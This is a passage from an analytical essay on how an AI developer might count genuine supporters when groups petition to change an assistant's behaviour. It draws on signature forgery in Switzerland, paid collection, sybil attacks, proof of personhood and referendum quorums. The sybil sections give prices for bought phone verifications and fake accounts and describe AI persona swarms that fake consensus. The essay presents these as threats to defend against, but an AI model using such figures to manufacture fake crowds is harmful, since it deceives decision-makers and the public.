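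Oregon relies more on samples. Under Oregon Administrative Rules' *Statistical Sampling Procedures for State Petitions*, officials check 1,000 signatures and, if those are not enough to accept the petition, enlarge the sample to at least 5% of the total. If the petition falls short on the combined sample, officials do not do a full count. Its sponsors may submit more signatures before the deadline, but a petition filed on the last day can fail after officials have checked as little as 5% of its signatures.

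### The Swiss forgery affair

Swiss officials check every signature, but they cannot routinely compare handwriting as Washington's officials do, because the electoral roll contains no specimen signatures. A signer must write their name by hand, sign, and give an address and date of birth. The local authority, usually the commune, looks the person up on the roll and notes whether they have already signed. Somebody who knows a voter's name, address and date of birth can therefore write an entry that looks valid.

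Prosecutors suspect that people working for commercial collection firms invented entries on a large scale. The best-documented case involves the campaign for an initiative on civic duty. *Signature fraud shocks Switzerland* (Rutz, 2025) describes how the campaign hired a Lausanne firm in early 2023, which reportedly delivered 10,000 signatures in a month at 4.50 Swiss francs each. Communes rejected between 35% and 90% of them, when about 10% is normal. The names and addresses were mostly right, as if copied from letterboxes, but the birth dates were wrong. Some people appeared up to five times in different handwriting. The campaign's committee went to the Attorney General in June 2023, and the newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger* made the affair public in September 2024.

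The Swiss Federal Chancellery filed its first criminal complaint over suspect signatures in 2022. Its third, announced in January 2025, concerned about 21,000 signatures for five initiatives. Communes had already rejected most of them, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss authorities file criminal complaint for false signatures*. A year later, federal police searched firms that collect signatures for pay. By then, the authorities had flagged about 30,000 suspect signatures for around 20 initiatives since 2022, according to Reuters' *Switzerland probes suspected forgery of signatures for popular initiatives* (2026).

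The affected campaigns had little in common politically, as one would expect if the motive was money. Swissinfo named a pro-nuclear initiative, one on Swiss neutrality and one to ban imports of cruelly produced fur. One complaint alleges that some firms collected signatures nobody had ordered and then pressed committees to accept them.

The Swiss government says no reliable evidence shows that any vote came about only through forged signatures. It also said it had no legal basis for rechecking signatures or suspending pending initiatives, according to Swissinfo's *Collecting of vote signatures to continue in Switzerland as planned*. Rutz's claim that some votes should not have taken place goes further than the evidence. Thirty thousand suspect signatures across 20 initiatives average 1,500 per initiative, or 1.5% of the requirement, and many of them never counted toward it.

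But the evidence that the government says is missing would be very hard to obtain. The Chancellery destroys the signature sheets once the government has confirmed the result of the vote, and it makes no digital copies. It also has no figures on how many signatures the communes rejected. A forger who got the birth dates right might never have attracted suspicion. Forgeries probably decided few cases, if any, but nobody can recheck initiatives that went to a vote years ago.

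### Stricter checks and their cost

Since early 2024 the Chancellery has also examined entries that communes rejected, because a cluster of wrong birth dates or repeated names can indicate forgery. *Stimmrechtsbescheinigung* (Bundeskanzlei, 2026), a guide for communes, asks them to report such patterns and keep the sheets.

A voluntary code of conduct followed in 2026. It asks committees and firms, among other things, to make commercially collected sheets traceable. Bundeskanzlei's *Verhaltenskodex Unterschriftensammlungen für Volksinitiativen und fakultative Referenden* (2026) lists those that had joined by 9 July, including several parties, trade unions and commercial firms. Three of the four parties in the Swiss government were not on the list. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland launches new code of conduct for signature collections for referendums*, the Chancellery reported a sharp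 fall in suspected cases when it launched the code. Something earlier must therefore have caused the fall, most likely the tighter checks and the threat of prosecution.

Those checks also exclude real people. According to the Chancellery, officials now have less room for leniency when someone else has filled in everything except the signature, because such entries are easier to forge and the forgeries are harder to detect. This can affect anyone who finds writing difficult. Swiss law lets a person who cannot write ask another voter to complete the entry, but the helper has to follow an exact form of words. *Bundesrat meldet Erfolg gegen «Unterschriften-Bschiss»* (Bernet, 2026) reports a foundation's November 2026 estimate that officials had struck out about 10,000 signatures within a year that they would previously have accepted. If the estimate is right, the stricter checks excluded a third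 as many signatures in one year as the authorities had flagged as suspect in more than three years.

In October 2026, a high number of invalid signatures ended a Swiss initiative to ease planning rules for solar plants (Swissinfo, *Invalid signatures halt Swiss vote to ease solar power plant rules*, 2026). Signature sheets can also get lost on their way from collector to commune and back. The backers of a failed food safety initiative filed a legal complaint claiming that thousands of their signatures went missing (Swissinfo, *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails*, 2026).

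Electronic collection would remove the need to sign by hand and send signatures by post. The European Citizens' Initiative already accepts online signatures, but Switzerland is still preparing trials. By June 2026 both chambers of Parliament had agreed on a legal basis for trials limited in time and possibly to certain places, and only a final vote, considered a formality, remained. The government planned to decide at the end of 2026 whether to start. Netzwoche's *Gesetzliche Grundlage für E-Collecting ist bereit für die Schlussabstimmung* (2024, since updated) also reports that the lower house rejected purely digital collection and wants handwritten signatures to remain possible.

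One open design question is whether an electronic signature should record who collected it. In a consultation by the Bundeskanzlei (2026), which drew only seven contributions on this point, participants noted that such a record could expose suspicious patterns but could also reveal how individuals in a small commune had signed. The privacy risk would be greater if a developer ran petitions on its own platform, since it could link every signature to the signer's account.

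### What a count measures when collectors are paid

Swiss committees now regularly hire professionals to collect at least some of their signatures. Rutz writes that they do so mainly when a campaign is struggling to reach its target. Committees therefore spend this money when the threshold would otherwise have stopped the campaign.

Before the pandemic, firms charged between 1.50 and 2.50 francs per signature. The price has since risen to as much as 7.50, of which the collector receives only a part. Analysts of US campaigns use a more informative measure, the cost per required signature, which is total spending on collection divided by the number of signatures that the law demands. It is higher than the advertised price, because sponsors have to buy spares. If one signature in ten is invalid, a Swiss committee needs about 111,000 to end up with 100,000. For a committee that bought all of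 them, the costs would be:

| Price per signature (francs) | Cost per required signature (francs) | Cost of the initiative (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 1.67 | 167,000 |
| 2.50 | 2.78 | 278,000 |
| 4.50 | 5.00 | 500,000 |
| 7.50 | 8.33 | 833,000 |

Forgery raises the cost of each valid signature. At the rejection rates in the civic duty case, a price of 4.50 francs per signature becomes 6.92 to 45 francs per valid signature.

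Signatures gathered by paid collectors still give some information about support, because every genuine signer agreed to sign and collectors have to approach more people when a proposal is unpopular. But a rich sponsor can pay for the extra hours. As long as a modest minority of passers-by will sign, a count above some level of funding mainly shows that the campaign could afford to collect it. That may be acceptable when the signatures only earn a vote, which the sponsor can still lose, but it would be a bad basis for granting a group the change it asks for.

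The official count can also understate support. In October 2026, the committees behind two Swiss referendums reported more than 100,000 signatures for the one on the minimum wage and more than 130,000 for the one on nuclear power. The official figures were much lower. Urech (2026) explains in *Gemeinden geschont* that this was partly because thousands of signatures had gone uncertified to spare the authorities work. A referendum needs only 50,000 signatures, and extra signatures have no legal effect. A developer should therefore not rank groups by how far they exceeded a threshold, since some will have stopped counting once they passed it.

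Rahel Estermann, the general secretary of the Swiss Greens, says in Rutz's article that paying collectors per signature gives them a strong incentive to cheat, and suggests an hourly wage instead. The canton of Neuchâtel banned commercial signature collection in 2021. The upper house of the national Parliament rejected a ban in September 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate rejects ban on commercial signature collection for referendums* (2026).

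American states have less freedom to restrict paid signature collection. In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the US Supreme Court struck down Colorado's ban on paying collectors, reasoning that asking people to sign a petition is political speech. Federal appeals courts have since split over narrower laws that ban only payment per signature. One upheld Oregon's ban in *Prete v. Bradbury* (2006), and another struck down Ohio's in *Citizens for Tax Reform v. Deters* (2008).

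A ban would not make groups equal, because volunteers' time is unevenly distributed too. Estermann says that her party's volunteers used to collect 20 to 30 signatures an hour and now collect 10 to 15, because people on the street have become suspicious. At the midpoints of those ranges, collecting 111,000 signatures used to take about 4,400 hours and now takes about 8,900, which an established party can find more easily than a new group can. Paying collectors by the hour seems the better compromise, since it lets a group hire help without rewarding collectors for each name they invent. The case is even stronger online, where inventing a name can take a fraction of a second.

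### Requirements for geographic spread

Some rules require signatures from several places as well as a minimum total. A European Citizens' Initiative must reach a minimum in at least seven of the 27 member countries. Each country's minimum is its number of seats in the European Parliament multiplied by 720, the total number of seats. Germany, with 96 seats, needs 69,120 signatures, and Malta, with six, needs 4,320.

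The rule allows one large country to supply almost all the signatures. The six lowest minimums total 30,960, so an initiative could qualify with about 969,000 signatures from that country and the rest from Malta, Luxembourg, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia and Slovenia. The minimums are also a larger share of the population in small countries, because those countries have more seats relative to their size. Malta's minimum is about 0.8% of its population, compared with about 0.08% for Germany.

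Supporters of spread requirements argue that a law for a whole state should have some support throughout it. Without such a requirement, sponsors can collect every signature in the largest city, where collection is cheapest, and rural voters may first hear of a proposal when it is already on the ballot. Opponents reply that rural voters can still vote against it. They add that a spread rule raises the cost of collection, which favours sponsors who can pay, and can let a small area block a measure for everyone else.

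The US Supreme Court considered the unequal weight of signatures in *Moore v. Ogilvie* (1969), a case about candidates rather than ballot measures. Illinois required independent candidates for presidential elector to collect 25,000 signatures, including 200 from each of at least 50 of its 102 counties. Voters in the 49 largest counties, who made up 93.4% of those registered, could not nominate a candidate by themselves, while the few voters in the other 53 could. The court held that this violated equal protection, the constitutional rule against treating citizens unequally without good reason. A federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to ballot measures in *Idaho Coalition United for Bears v. Cenarrusa* (2003) and struck down a requirement for signatures from half of Idaho's counties.

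States responded by switching from counties to electoral districts, which have roughly equal populations. In *Angle v. Miller* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld Nevada's requirement for signatures from every congressional district. In *Semple v. Griswold* (2019), another upheld Colorado's requirement that a constitutional amendment have signatures from 2% of the registered voters in each of the 35 state senate districts.

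Equal districts give every signature the same weight, but any district can still veto a proposal. In a state with 35 districts of 100,000 voters each and a rule requiring signatures from 2% of voters in every district, a proposal that gets exactly 2% in each qualifies with 70,000 signatures. A proposal that gets 10% in 34 districts and 1.9% in the last fails with 341,900. Idaho's Supreme Court found this kind of burden too heavy in *Reclaim Idaho v. Denney* (2021), when it struck down a law that required signatures from 6% of voters in each of 35 legislative districts. The court relied on the right to propose laws under Idaho's constitution, so its ruling does not bind other states. Arizona voters rejected a similar rule in 2024.

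Switzerland does not require signatures to be spread across regions, but an initiative needs a majority of the cantons to win the vote. A campaign can therefore reach the ballot with support from one region, but cannot win with that alone. This seems better than a spread requirement for signatures because people elsewhere can vote themselves instead of being represented by whoever a collector happened to stop in the street.

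For an AI system, the case for a spread rule depends on whom the change would affect. If a church with two million members in a single country wants a setting that only they will use, requiring signatures from six more countries seems unnecessary. If the church wants every user's assistant to stop scheduling meetings on its rest day, the change would also affect people in other countries, so it is reasonable to ask for some evidence of support among them.

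## Counting real people online

Officials in Washington State and Switzerland can check a petition's signers against an electoral roll. An AI developer has only accounts, and one person can open several. In a sybil attack, one actor poses as many people by controlling many identities, much as someone might forge signatures on a paper petition.

### What Douceur proved

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), studied the problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers share work without a central server. Such a network might keep copies of a file on five machines so that no single failure destroys it. The copies don't provide that protection if the five machines are one machine using five names. Douceur proved that a network cannot rule out such false identities unless a trusted authority confirms that each identity belongs to a different participant. The exceptions require assumptions about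 resources and timing that he considered unrealistic for a large system.

Without an authority, a participant can only test strangers directly or take the word of others. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose each identity must show that it has some resource, for example by solving a computing puzzle. An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as 50 participants.
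2. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources for one identity after another, without limit.
3. Suppose the network admits anyone for whom q existing identities vouch. Attackers who already hold q identities can vouch for as many new ones as they like.
4. If honest participants do their testing at different times, even a weak attacker can show a different identity to each batch of q testers. With 10,000 honest participants and q = 100, the attacker gains 100 identities.

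The argument also applies to people. Wealth varies far more than computing power, so a test that takes a little money or time from each supporter will hardly slow down a rich organiser. Douceur also pointed out that systems that seem to need no authority often depend on a hidden one, such as the body that allocates internet addresses. A developer who asks users for a phone number similarly relies on phone companies to limit how many numbers one person can get.

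### The price of a crowd

If an attacker can buy identities at a steady price, a headcount threshold is only as strong as this product:

cost of faking a threshold = cost of one extra identity × number of supporters required

Many platforms text a code to each new user's phone number, and sellers with large banks of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The last column multiplies them by 50,000, the minimum membership in Slovakia's law on religions.

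| Country of the phone number | Price per verification | Cost of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $246,500 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $162,000 |
| United States | $0.26 | $13,000 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $5,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $4,000 |

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. Fake accounts cost somewhat more than the table shows because some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% with another. At 21%, a buyer who had to pay for every failure would spend about $1.24 per working account. Even then, 50,000 accounts would cost only $62,000, and the buyer could reuse them to support another group the following month.

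A developer can raise either the required number of supporters or the cost of an extra identity. Doubling the required number doubles what an attacker must spend but excludes more genuine groups. A check that makes extra identities very expensive is better for small groups, provided that the first identity costs almost nothing, since each genuine supporter needs one.

### Fake comments in public consultations

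In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecommunications, received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting the repeal, or about 49 cents each. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments, and investigators could not trace another 1.6 million. Anyone counting the comments would have thought the country was almost evenly divided, but most of that apparent division came from the industry campaign and the teenager.

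The industry's contractors mostly used the names and addresses of real people and falsely claimed that these people had agreed to take part. One contractor copied details that had been stolen in a data breach. Exposing the fraud would have required asking these people whether they had commented, because checking a register would only have shown that they existed. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, but three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties.

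The number of comments did not bind the commission. According to the campaign's internal documents, its organisers wanted to give the chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for a repeal he already favoured. A fake crowd can therefore be worth millions even if passing a threshold earns only a hearing.

More recent campaigns are harder to judge. In June 2025, a Southern California air quality agency voted 7 to 5 to reject a plan to charge fees on gas appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments through a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* (2026) reports that the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and Planning Magazine puts that sample at roughly 175. Five people replied, and three of them said they had not written to the agency.

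Three out of five is consistent with a true rate of fake comments anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the people who replied were typical. The agency drew no firm conclusion. The use of AI does not show that a comment is fake, since someone who asks a program to write a letter and then approves it has still expressed a view. The influence implied by "swayed" in the headline is also hard to prove, because almost 40 local governments opposed the plan and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue.

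Investigators often find fake accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be independent, such as identical wording or synchronised posting, but AI removes this older clue. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe groups of AI agents that have lasting identities, vary their tone and adapt to replies while pursuing a common aim. They warn that such swarms could make communities that have little contact with each other appear to agree.

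According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), the components of fully autonomous swarms existed by October 2026, but nobody had shown that such swarms were in wide use. Full autonomy matters less for meeting a threshold than for spreading propaganda, because an organiser who needs 50,000 supporters on one day can direct the personas personally, and the personas don't have to persuade anyone.

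### Documents and bodies

Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the system. In the most familiar version, the developer confirms that a government identity document is genuine, belongs to the person presenting it, and has not been used on the service before.

About 850 million people have no official identification, according to figures cited in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). Checking identity documents also depends on the honesty of the state. A government can make a group look larger by issuing documents to people who do not exist, or smaller by withholding documents from its members. When the check takes place by video, an AI-generated face could copy the movements an examiner asks for.

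Biometric systems measure the body instead. The best known is World, formerly Worldcoin, which uses a device called the Orb to photograph a person's face and irises before issuing a World ID. Torpey reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026) that Zoom's business customers can now use World ID to show that a participant is human. People in more than 150 countries can download World's app, but they still have to visit an Orb for this kind of proof (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026).

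The check excludes people who live far from an Orb, refuse to be scanned, or live where the authorities have intervened. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the scanning to stop in 2024, calling the collection of images excessive. In 2025 a Kenyan court ordered the project to delete its data, and the Philippine privacy regulator ordered it to cease. Both said that offering people cryptocurrency had undermined their consent.

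A biometric system can also mistake a newcomer for an existing member, and the risk grows with the number of members. If two different people's irises matched once in a billion comparisons, a newcomer compared with ten million members would have about a 1% chance of being wrongly rejected.

Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024), cite allegations that World IDs once sold for $30. At that price, 50,000 IDs would cost $1.5 million, more than a hundred times the price of the same number of US phone verifications. This is a large improvement, but a company or a state could still afford it. Sam Altman also co-founded World and runs OpenAI, so if OpenAI relied on World IDs to decide which groups had standing, groups it turned away could reasonably ask for a different verifier.

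### Vouching, ceremonies and deposits

Social vouching relies on people who know the applicant. In the Proof of Humanity system, an applicant posts a video and a deposit, and at least one existing member vouches for them. For several days any member can challenge the application, and the challenger wins the deposit if an online court agrees. The vouching requirement excludes people who know no members. It also has the weakness in Douceur's third step, because a dishonest member can vouch for fake applicants, who can then vouch for more. Vouching is especially risky for group standing, since the people best placed to vouch for a believer are other believers, who benefit if the group reaches its threshold.

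Simultaneous events rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. The computer scientist Bryan Ford has worked on in-person versions for two decades. *Personhood*, Ford's list of work, includes a 2006 proposal for "Sybil parties". The network Idena held its events online. Every one to three weeks, all participants started at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate that a quick person could occasionally pass for two people and very rarely for three.

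The puzzles stopped bots during the study period, from 2019 to 2022, but the researchers warned that newer AI models might solve them, so a developer would be unwise to rely on them now. Gathering in person avoids that problem but excludes carers, shift workers and people who cannot travel. Timing can matter too, since an event on a Saturday would exclude the very believers who want the assistant to observe their rest day.

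Requiring a deposit tests whether a supporter can afford to go without some money for a while. Deposits exclude poor people, and they deter cheating less than their size suggests, because an attacker who escapes detection gets the money back. Suppose each supporter deposits $20 for three months. If the money could have earned 5% a year, the deposit costs a successful attacker 25 cents per identity in lost interest. If the developer catches one fake in ten and keeps its deposit, the expected cost rises by $2, to $2.25. Most of the expected cost therefore comes from detection, although the attacker would still need $1 million up front to create 50,000 identities.

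### Credentials that hide the holder's name

A personhood credential is a digital token showing that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes three parties to the arrangement: a user, an issuer and a service provider. In the design by Adler and colleagues, whose team included staff from OpenAI and Microsoft, it works as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, confirms that the applicant is a person and has not already received one of its credentials. Part of this happens offline, for instance by having the applicant appear in person.
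2. The applicant stores the credential on a phone.
3. When she joins a service, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that she holds a valid credential.
4. The service receives a pseudonym that stays the same whenever she uses the credential there, so she cannot register twice. Other services receive different pseudonyms, and nobody can link them, even if the services and the issuer compare records.

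A developer could treat each petition as a separate service. It would then know that 50,000 different people had signed without knowing which of its accounts they used. British Columbia already issues a similar credential.

The system excludes anyone the issuer excludes, so people without passports cannot get a credential based on them. A dishonest issuer can create false holders, and real holders can lose or sell their credentials. The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately. If a developer accepted five issuers, one person could hold five credentials, and 50,000 signatures could come from as few as 10,000 people. Accepting fewer issuers reduces this duplication but gives each of them more power over who counts.

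The credential shows that a supporter is one person, but because it hides her name, it doesn't show that she belongs to the religion. This hardly matters for an accommodation for members, because anyone who wants the rest-day setting can switch it on. But if the religious body asks for a vote on behalf of its members, the developer also needs evidence of membership.

### Real people under someone else's control

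Idena is the best evidence of what can happen after a system succeeds in admitting only real people. Its founders wanted each person to have one vote and one share of the rewards, which were worth $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work every few weeks. It peaked at 15,778 participants. One of the study's three authors founded Idena and another holds its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

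Ohlhaver and colleagues found that 23 organisers controlled at least 40% of the accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards by May 2022. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts. The organisers recruited participants to solve the puzzles, held the secret keys to the participants' accounts and collected the rewards. The participants were real and, apart from the rare quick solver, unique, but they didn't decide what their accounts did.

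The evidence is stronger for control than for exploitation. Transaction records showed that outsiders had access to the keys of accounts in the 31 largest pools. Ohlhaver and colleagues found no advertising for a service that manages keys and no complaints from customers of one, so they consider it unlikely that participants handed over their keys voluntarily. Two large operators, in Russia and Indonesia, also confirmed that they paid participants, and the evidence included photographs of children taking part. But these two operators controlled only about 14% of accounts, so exploitation is an inference for the rest.

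Idena had already made it hard to sell an account outright by locking away a fifth of each participant's rewards. Withdrawing this money cancelled the account's verified status, so a seller could take the buyer's payment, withdraw the money and leave the buyer with an unverified account. Organisers responded by paying for people's time instead. Paying 50,000 people $2 to $14 each for a single signature would cost $100,000 to $700,000. The actual cost might be lower, since Idena's operators could keep most of the rewards.

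Idena limited the damage by giving each pool one vote, however many accounts it contained. Independent accounts were about 27% of the total but held about 89% of the voting power, and they used it to change the system.

An AI developer could not simply copy this rule, because members of a church also act together, often at a leader's request, and discounting coordinated accounts would reduce a congregation of 5,000 to one supporter. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that hostile coordination is hard to tell from a genuine grassroots campaign. The two differ in whether members can refuse. A developer could let supporters withdraw privately at any time and ask them again after some months, without telling the organisers how anyone answered. Organisers who held their members' keys could still answer for them, so the second request would need a new check that the person is present.

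### Counting money instead of people

Some online organisations avoid sybil attacks by counting tokens instead of people. Under token voting, each token carries one vote and anyone can buy tokens. A holder with 10,000 tokens has 10,000 votes whether she keeps them in one account or a hundred, so extra identities give her no additional votes.

This turns the vote into a measure of wealth. If two million believers hold one token each, a company with three million tokens outvotes them. Some designers try to soften this by giving large holders fewer votes per token, for example by making votes equal to the square root of tokens held. The sybil problem then returns:

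- One account with 10,000 tokens has √10,000 = 100 votes.
- One hundred accounts with 100 tokens each have 100 × √100 = 1,000 votes.

Splitting her holding has given the owner ten times as many votes. Any formula that gives large holders fewer votes per token rewards such splitting, so it needs an identity check. A developer can do without proof of personhood only if it is willing to let wealth determine the result, which would defeat the purpose of asking how many people share a preference.

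### A safety margin

No check catches every fake account, so a developer has to require more verified supporters than the number of real people it wants to establish. Suppose a developer has one million verified accounts and knows that at most 1% are fake. All 10,000 of those fakes could back the same group, so to establish that the group has 10,000 real supporters, the developer must require 20,000 verified ones.

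It is tempting to apply the 1% to the group, which would put the number of fakes among 10,000 supporters at 100. That would be right if fakes were spread evenly across the service, but an attacker would put them where they count. All 10,000 fakes could join one group, and a group with 10,000 verified supporters might then contain no real people. The safe requirement is:

verified supporters needed = real supporters required + (maximum share of fakes × all verified accounts)

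Here that is 10,000 + (0.01 × 1,000,000) = 20,000.

The margin depends on the size of the service, not the size of the group. If 1% of one billion verified accounts were fake, the margin would be ten million, and a group would need 10,010,000 verified supporters to prove that it had 10,000 real ones. To keep the margin at 10,000, the service would have to reduce fakes to one account in 100,000. Limiting eligibility can help, because if only the million accounts in one country may sign, fakes registered elsewhere cannot join the petition.

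The formula also requires the maximum share of fakes, which developers may struggle to supply. In 2024 Adler and colleagues found no standard way to measure how many accounts on a platform are run by AI. If the share must also include accounts under an organiser's control, Idena's experience suggests it could be very high. At 40%, the group in the example would need 410,000 verified supporters.

A developer can replace most of the margin with a second, stricter check on a random sample of the group. If 1% of a group's supporters were fake, 300 random checks would find no fakes only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A group with 10,200 verified supporters that passes all 300 checks therefore very probably has at least 10,098 real ones, without having to find another 10,000 people. The method works only if the people sampled respond, and in the California case about 170 of the 175 did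 not. Counting silence as proof of fraud would penalise groups whose members have reason to avoid official questions.

### What the checks cost vulnerable groups

For a persecuted minority, proving that its members are real can be more dangerous than having no standing. If a developer collects their names for a harmless purpose, a hostile government could still obtain the list through a court order or a data breach, and it would then be as dangerous as a list of believers held by the state. Schroeder and colleagues warn that real-identity rules may deter bots but endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers who rely on anonymity.

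Because some members will avoid a check out of fear, a group must be larger than the formal requirement:

real members needed = verified supporters needed ÷ share of members willing to verify

The following invented example returns to the service with one million accounts and the goal of proving 10,000 real supporters.

| Check | Maximum share of fakes | Verified supporters needed | Members needed, ordinary group (share willing) | Members needed, persecuted group (share willing) |
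|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 5% | 60,000 | 66,667 (90%) | 100,000 (60%) |
| Anonymous credential | 1% | 20,000 | 28,571 (70%) | 50,000 (40%) |
| Named government identity | 0.5% | 15,000 | 25,000 (60%) | 150,000 (10%) |

With these figures, named identity is slightly better than the anonymous credential for an ordinary group and three times worse for a persecuted one. A developer who tested the checks only on an ordinary group would choose the one that serves the persecuted group worst. Different figures would change the ranking, but a check that frightens away nine in ten members must be extremely accurate to make up for it.

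If a group wants a setting that only its own members will use, a phone number may be enough. A change for everyone justifies a stricter check, and an anonymous credential seems the best choice where one is available. Giving a name should still be optional. People without a credential need another route, such as a trusted local organisation that confirms a count of members without revealing their names. This has the weaknesses of vouching, so the developer could accept the count as enough to hear the group's case but ask for stronger proof before changing anything for other users.

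Anonymous credentials also protect less than members may assume. Adler and colleagues point out that they do not stop services from tracking people in other ways. If a believer signs anonymously but never uses her account between sunset on Friday and sunset on Saturday, the developer could probably guess her religion from its usage logs.

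## Turnout and approval quorums

A group that collects enough genuine signatures usually earns a hearing or a vote. A quorum is a further threshold on the vote itself. *Referendums in Europe*, an analysis of the rules in European states, distinguishes two kinds. Under a participation quorum, a vote counts only if enough people take part. Under an approval quorum, a proposal passes only if a large enough share of all eligible voters vote for it, and it normally also needs more votes for than against.

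A quorum determines whether a group's decision is binding, not whether the group may be heard. In Portugal, a referendum is binding only if more than half of registered electors vote, according to International IDEA's *Quorum requirements for a referendum to be valid*. Portugal voted on legalising abortion in 1998 and 2007, and turnout fell short of the quorum both times. A majority of those voting in 2007 were in favour, but the missed quorum left Parliament free to follow them or not. Parliament legalised abortion that July, as Herrera and Mattozzi recount in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (2010).

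### How opponents win by staying at home

Suppose a group has 100 eligible voters and a participation quorum of 50%. If 30 vote for a proposal and 15 against, turnout is 45 and the proposal fails. If six more opponents vote, turnout rises to 51 and the proposal passes by 30 votes to 21, so the extra votes against it cause it to pass. Under an approval quorum of 25%, it passes in both cases, because 30 of the 100 eligible voters vote for it and they outnumber the opponents who vote.

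| Votes for | Votes against | Turnout | 50% participation quorum | 25% approval quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 45 | Fails | Passes |
| 30 | 21 | 51 | Passes | Passes |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | Fails | Passes |
| 30 | 31 | 61 | Fails | Fails |

Under the participation quorum, opponents who expect to be outnumbered do better by staying home. A boycott works whenever supporters cannot reach the quorum by themselves, and everyone who doesn't vote because they are ill, busy or indifferent adds to its effect. Under the approval quorum, a vote against a proposal can never help it, so opponents gain nothing by abstaining. They may still not bother to vote if they expect supporters to fall short of the quorum.

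A boycott can also backfire. Suppose the participation quorum is 40%, and 42% of eligible voters support the proposal while 45% oppose it. If only the supporters vote, turnout is 42% and the proposal passes, although its opponents could have defeated it by voting.

### What the models assume and find

Herrera and Mattozzi model a referendum as a contest between two campaigns, one for a reform and one for the status quo. Each decides how much to spend on getting its own supporters to vote, without knowing what the other will spend. The share of the population that favours the reform is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Each voter finds voting more or less of a nuisance, and votes only if the campaign's effort outweighs that. In their worked example, winning is worth 4 units to either campaign, and a campaign that spends x units brings out a fraction 1 − e⁻ˣ of its supporters. The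 result depends on the quorum:

| Participation quorum | Spending for the status quo | Spending for the reform | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above about 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With a 40% quorum, the status quo campaign spends nothing and relies on low turnout. The reform campaign spends 1.19 units, which brings out about 70% of its supporters. Those supporters are half the population on average, so expected turnout is 35%. To meet the quorum on their own, they must be at least 57% of the population (0.40 ÷ 0.70), which happens about 43% of the time.

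Without a quorum, turnout would have averaged 50%, above the 40% that the quorum was meant to secure. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the quorum paradox. They calculate that an organisation can avoid it only by setting the quorum at less than half the turnout it wants. One that wants 50% would need a quorum below 25%, which is too low to reassure most people.

In the 25% row, the quorum surprisingly raises the reform's chance of passing. The status quo campaign has saved its money, and the reform's supporters reach this low quorum without the campaign's help more often than not. *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2010) also finds that quorums can work against the status quo, using a different kind of model in which each voter considers the chance that a single vote will decide the result. A quorum is therefore an unreliable way to protect existing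 arrangements.

Theorists disagree about approval quorums. An early version of Herrera and Mattozzi's paper concluded that approval and participation quorums always lead to the same behaviour. That is plausible if a boycott is total, because every vote cast is then in favour, so turnout equals approval. *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums* (Maniquet and Morelli, 2015) assumes that the size of the voting population is uncertain. It finds that a participation quorum can block reforms that the designer of the vote would want and pass others that the designer would not. An approval quorum avoids both faults, and does better even when the designer's aim is to ensure that enough people take part.

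### Evidence from real votes and a laboratory

*Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2010) examined all referendums held between 1970 and 2007 in the countries that then made up the European Union. Participation quorums increased abstention by more than ten percentage points. But countries choose their own rules, so some of the difference could come from other features of the countries with quorums.

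A laboratory experiment avoids that problem because the researchers choose the rule. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2015) tested both kinds of quorum and found that each reduced participation and made organised boycotts much more likely. The effect was significantly larger under the participation quorum. This supports Maniquet and Morelli's ranking of the two, but not the idea that an approval quorum does not reduce turnout.

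From 1997, Oregon required 50% turnout for local votes on property taxes. Of the 1,117 measures that Herrera and Mattozzi cite, 141, or about one in eight, failed because of the quorum. About 70 of those would have passed if enough extra people had voted to meet the quorum, even if they had all voted no. Most people who skipped these votes probably forgot about them, so the figures don't prove that anybody organised a boycott.

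### The Venice Commission's advice and Italy's referendums

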